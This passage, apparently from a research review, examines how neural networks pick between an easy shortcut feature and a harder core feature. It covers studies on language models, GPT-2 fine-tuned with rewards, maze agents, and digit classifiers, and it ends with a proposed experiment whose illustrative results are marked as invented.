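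The direction of the errors is harder to judge because the task has only two answers. A model that misclassifies an ungrammatical sentence containing the shortcut must call it grammatical, which is also the answer the shortcut indicates. A model that called everything grammatical would make the same mistake. But the models rarely misclassified ungrammatical sentences without the shortcut, so they weren't calling everything grammatical.

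The measurement closely resembles the task it is meant to predict. To estimate a feature's description length, Lovering and colleagues trained a copy of the same model, with all its weights adjustable, to distinguish the exceptions from sentences that contained both features. The main task requires the same distinction, so the measurement can predict the result well without explaining it. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes reliance, and suggest altering extractability with extra training before the main task.

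### The same test with rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rewards in place of labels. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review, and a second model scored how positive the result was. The researchers added small markings to the prompts to serve as the core and shortcut features. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the core feature and for negative text if it didn't. The last column gives the share of exceptions GPT-2 needed before it did well on prompts with only the shortcut.

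| Core feature | Shortcut | Relative MDL | Exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of 6/10 or higher | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

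The account predicts exactly this order. The top and bottom rows are especially informative because they use the same two features with their roles swapped. When training includes no exceptions, the two tasks have the same kinds of training prompt, and GPT-2 apparently relied on the dash in both. This counted as a failure in one task and a success in the other only because the researchers had chosen different core features.

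The 50% in the top row is less impressive than it looks. At that level, half the prompts are exceptions, a quarter contain both features and a quarter contain neither, so 75% lack the core feature. A model that always writes negative text is right on all of that 75%, including every exception. GPT-2 seems to have done this, since its reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Training with the exceptions stopped it from relying on the dash, but it did not learn to count spaces.

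Results were also mixed on prompts that contained the core feature alone, which never occurred in training. More exceptions helped in the task with ratings but not in most of the others. This may be because the training prompts also fit a third rule, "write positive text if both features are present". A theory about which of two features a network relies on does not cover a network that requires both.

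Cruz and colleagues found the same general trend with a larger GPT-2, with a task about toxic text and with a small transformer trained from scratch. But they discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training hadn't worked. This is realistic, since developers discard such models too, but it also removes some of the failures that a complete theory should predict.

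### What agents prefer in a maze

GPT-2 had been pretrained on text before its first reward, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from scratch. They trained 298 agents with different training histories in small mazes, where each agent had to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some mazes contained a distractor that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects (276 test environments) and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

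They first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This shows that the agents' choices were orderly, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the training history, because the scores came from watching the same agent choose.

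To predict choices from history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights:

1. Give each color and shape a value, starting slightly below zero. An object's value is roughly the sum of its color's value and its shape's value.
2. Simulate the first stage of training by raising the values until the simulated agent usually goes to its training object. Features that are more salient gain value faster.
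3. If there was a second stage, continue from the values that the first one produced.
4. Use the values to predict how often the agent will choose each object in a new pair.

The fitted salience was 8.9 for the cross shape, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond shape. Leaving aside smaller interactions between features, training on a red cross should therefore put about 8.9 / (8.9 + 4.5) = 66% of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond should put only 3.5 / (3.5 + 4.5) = 44% on it. As predicted, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. As in the language experiments, the preference depended on how easy a feature was compared with its rival.

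The researchers measured the fit with a loss that is zero when the predicted frequencies are exactly right. Guessing that all outcomes are equally likely gave a loss of 0.368, and their method gave 0.151. The best possible loss for any model that adds up feature values was 0.125, so the method closed about 89% of the gap between guessing and that best result. When comparing only the two objects, the method identified the preferred one 79.0% of the time, against 71.7% for a version that used only the last training stage. The loss was almost as low, at 0.153, for training histories left out of the fitting.

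This prediction draws on training history, but not on any measure taken before training. The researchers fitted the method's 57 numbers, most of which describe salience, to the behavior of other agents of the same kind. They show that one set of saliences works across many training histories. A full test of the account would require measuring the saliences independently. One result suggests this might be possible, since black had a very low salience and the maze walls were also black.

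Each agent also had only one random seed, which matters because in the experiments with yellow gems and red lines, identically trained agents could differ in which color they followed. Those agents mostly preferred the right color to the right shape, whereas shape tended to win in Brown and Young's mazes. Salience therefore depends on how a particular network processes a particular drawing, and can't be a fixed property of shape or color.

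Earlier training also affects what an agent learns. Values from the first stage persisted, and if the second object shared a feature with the first, the agent learned less about the new feature. Similarly, in animal conditioning, an established cue prevents an animal from learning about a new one. Measuring how easy features are to learn on an untrained network would miss this effect of earlier training. The practical effect seems small here, though, because ignoring the order of the stages raised the method's loss only from 0.151 to 0.153.

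### How much data it takes

The experiments so far varied the share of exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict what happens when the share stays the same and the dataset grows. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels. For N training examples, a rule costs

total cost = L + N × d

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and d is the number of bits per example still needed to correct its predictions. A shortcut has a low L and a higher d. The core rule has a higher L and a lower d, so it becomes cheaper overall once N exceeds

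N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_core)

In one of their set-ups, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer, and its color is right 75% of the time. Correcting the color rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the color rule (an invented figure), the network should switch from color to shape at about 1,000 / 0.81 ≈ 1,230 images. If color were right 95% of the time, the correction would take about 0.29 bits per label and the switch would come at about 3,500 images.

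More data can also do harm. In another set-up, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit's shape, and color alone carried no information. But each image had a faint pattern in its last column of pixels that showed whether red meant "high" or "low" in that image. To use this cue, a network had to memorize 100 patterns. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied mainly on shape, but with many more images they switched to the memorized patterns, which wouldn't help on images with new patterns. The unreliable cue was harder to learn, so the preference for simplicity kept networks from relying on it until the dataset was large enough.

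Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's cost by training networks on altered datasets in which only one feature was informative. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is the most exact confirmation discussed here, because the theory predicts the number of images at which a network switches and not just an order. However, the real networks switched gradually, and the theory has so far been tested only on small fully connected networks trained on digits.

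The account also explains why the same percentage of exceptions can be enough in one study and too little in another. A network may need a certain number of exceptions to learn a harder rule, and 5% is about 100 sentences in Lovering and colleagues' datasets but about 1,230 prompts in Cruz and colleagues' main experiment.

The theory assumes that training finds the rule that is easiest to learn, but it may not. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to decide whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a task that gets harder as the string gets longer. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers sometimes did worse when they had more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training examples also stayed low, so the problem was slow learning rather than learning the wrong rule. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when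 the number of steps grew with the dataset. A prediction based only on the amount of data would miss this effect.

### Is it one quantity?

Researchers use the term "availability" for images, "extractability" for text and "salience" for mazes. The claim in the last row of the first table could be true if these are three names for one quantity. If they are only loosely related, success in each domain would be evidence for a separate theory.

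| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification or size (Hermann and colleagues) | They set it when they build the data | Yes |
| Decodability (*What shapes feature representations?*) | They try to read the feature from an untrained network | Yes |
| Overlap with the network's kernel (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*) | They compare the feature with the patterns the network learns fastest | Yes |
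| Relative MDL (Lovering and colleagues, Cruz and colleagues) | They train copies of the model to detect each feature | Yes |
| Description cost (Marty and colleagues) | They train networks on data with one informative feature | Yes |
| Salience (Brown and Young) | They fit it to the choices of trained agents | No |

Object size, extractability and salience in the mazes are not currently the same quantity. A researcher sets the size of an object in a picture, while extractability depends on what a language model has already learned. But the measures used for text and for colored digits are closely related. Both add up a network's loss in predicting labels while it is still learning the feature, and Marty and colleagues then subtract the loss that remains once it has learned the feature. Salience in the mazes also acts as a learning speed in the simulation. A reasonable guess is that all of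 these quantities partly reflect how many examples a given network needs to learn a feature on its own.

Paren reviews several definitions of a "simple" feature, finds no consensus, and expects them to be highly correlated in practice because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the feature. That may be right for features that differ greatly in difficulty. It is less reassuring for close cases, and Paren's own results show that the kind of network matters. Transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled with complex features, whereas fully connected networks did the reverse and kept improving with more data. (The two kinds differed in size and training settings as well, so the architecture may not be the only reason.)

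The numbers don't transfer well between experiments, even when the measure is the same. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues both used artificial sequences in which the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers match, its relative MDL was about 0.001 in the first study and 0.29 in the second. The studies used different networks, and one chose from 50,000 symbols while the other used ten digits. Both studies ranked the four core features they tested in the same order of difficulty, which gives some support for a shared ranking, but a value such as 0.29 has no fixed meaning across experiments.

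Another gap in the account concerns prompting. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that it isn't straightforward to extend extractability to a model that picks up a rule from examples in its prompt. Learning from a prompt involves no fine-tuning, so there is no fine-tuning speed to measure.

### What the errors look like

The pattern of errors is more informative than a falling score, which is compatible with almost any explanation. The failures described in earlier sections produce different patterns.

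| Pattern | What happens | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | The answer changes when the cue changes | Pair the cue for one answer with the core feature for another | A robot carries out the task that matches the camera position |
| Default answer | The answer stays the same whatever the cue | Compare it with the best answer a network could give without seeing the input | GPT-2 always writes negative text |
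| Seed scatter | Some runs fail and others succeed | Repeat the training with many seeds | BERT scores between 0% and 66% on the same test |
| Repeated error | The agent makes the same mistake again after it has failed | Allow further attempts and record them | An agent guesses the same wrong label 20 times |

These checks need more than two possible answers. Suppose there are four, and a cue indicates a wrong one in each of 100 test cases. The network gets 60 of the cases wrong. If the cue had no influence, about a third of the errors, or 20, would match it by chance. If 50 match it, the network was probably following the cue. If 50 of the errors are the same answer regardless of the cue, the network was probably defaulting to that answer.

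The patterns can also occur together, as in the BERT runs, which showed both reliance on wrong cues and results that varied across random seeds. In such cases the shortcut account should predict the direction of the errors and how often they occur over many runs.

A network that can't learn the core feature will also produce some of these patterns. Researchers can test for this inability by training the network on the core feature alone, as Lovering and colleagues did.

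### One pair of features in three tasks

No study has yet compared images, text and agents using the same features and the same measure of ease. An experiment could do this with rows of five symbols, in which a circle, square, triangle or cross appears twice and the others once. The core feature would be which symbol is repeated, and the shortcut would be a letter at the end of the row. In training, K would nearly always appear with a repeated circle, L with a repeated square, and so on.

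- **Images.** A classifier sees a picture of the row and names the repeated symbol.
- **Text.** A language model reads the symbols' names and the letter, then names the repeated symbol.
- **Agents.** The row appears on the wall of a room with four doors, and only the door for the repeated symbol earns a reward. Every agent gets the same mix of rooms whatever it does, so that following the letter can't keep it away from the exceptions.

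Before the main training, the researchers would measure the relative MDL of the two features in each format. They would then adjust how conspicuous the letter is to create versions of each format with relative MDLs of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The letter would indicate the wrong symbol in 1% of the main training examples and in every test example.

The table shows invented results. The percentages are the share of test answers that follow the letter.

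| Relative MDL | Images, used to fit the rule | Text and agents, if one rule covers all three | Text and agents, if ease doesn't matter there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 65–95% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 45–75% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 15–45% | 45% |
| 2 | 10% | 0–25% | 45% |

The top and bottom rows would distinguish the hypotheses, but the total number of failures wouldn't, because the average for images is 45%, the same as in the last column. A third possibility is that text gives 98%, 90%, 65% and 35%. Reliance would then fall in the same order as for images but along a different curve. That would support a shared ranking but count against a single rule with the same numbers everywhere.

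The same runs would also test the remaining predictions. About 33% of wrong answers would match the letter by chance, so a share near that would count against the account, while a share above 80% in all three formats would support it. The researchers could also raise the share of exceptions until fewer than 10% of answers followed the letter. If image classifiers needed 5% exceptions at a relative MDL of 1 and 20% at 0.25, the other formats should need similar shares, provided the datasets are the same size. If agents needed 20% at both values, relative ease wouldn't explain how much evidence they require.

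The experiment would need 1,200 runs, with 100 for each combination of three formats and four levels of ease. If a single run tends to follow the letter either almost always or almost never, and 60% of runs follow it, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough for the ranges in the table. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 11 points. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents for a single maze study, so an experiment of this size is feasible with small networks.

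Even if the curves matched perfectly, ease might accompany the reliance without causing it. To test this, the researchers could first train some networks to notice repetition among other symbols, with different answers, until the relative MDL rose from 0.25 to 2, without changing the main training data. If ease is the cause, the share of answers that follow the letter should drop from about 80% to about 10% in all three formats. If it dropped for images but stayed near 80% for agents, the curves would have matched for different reasons.
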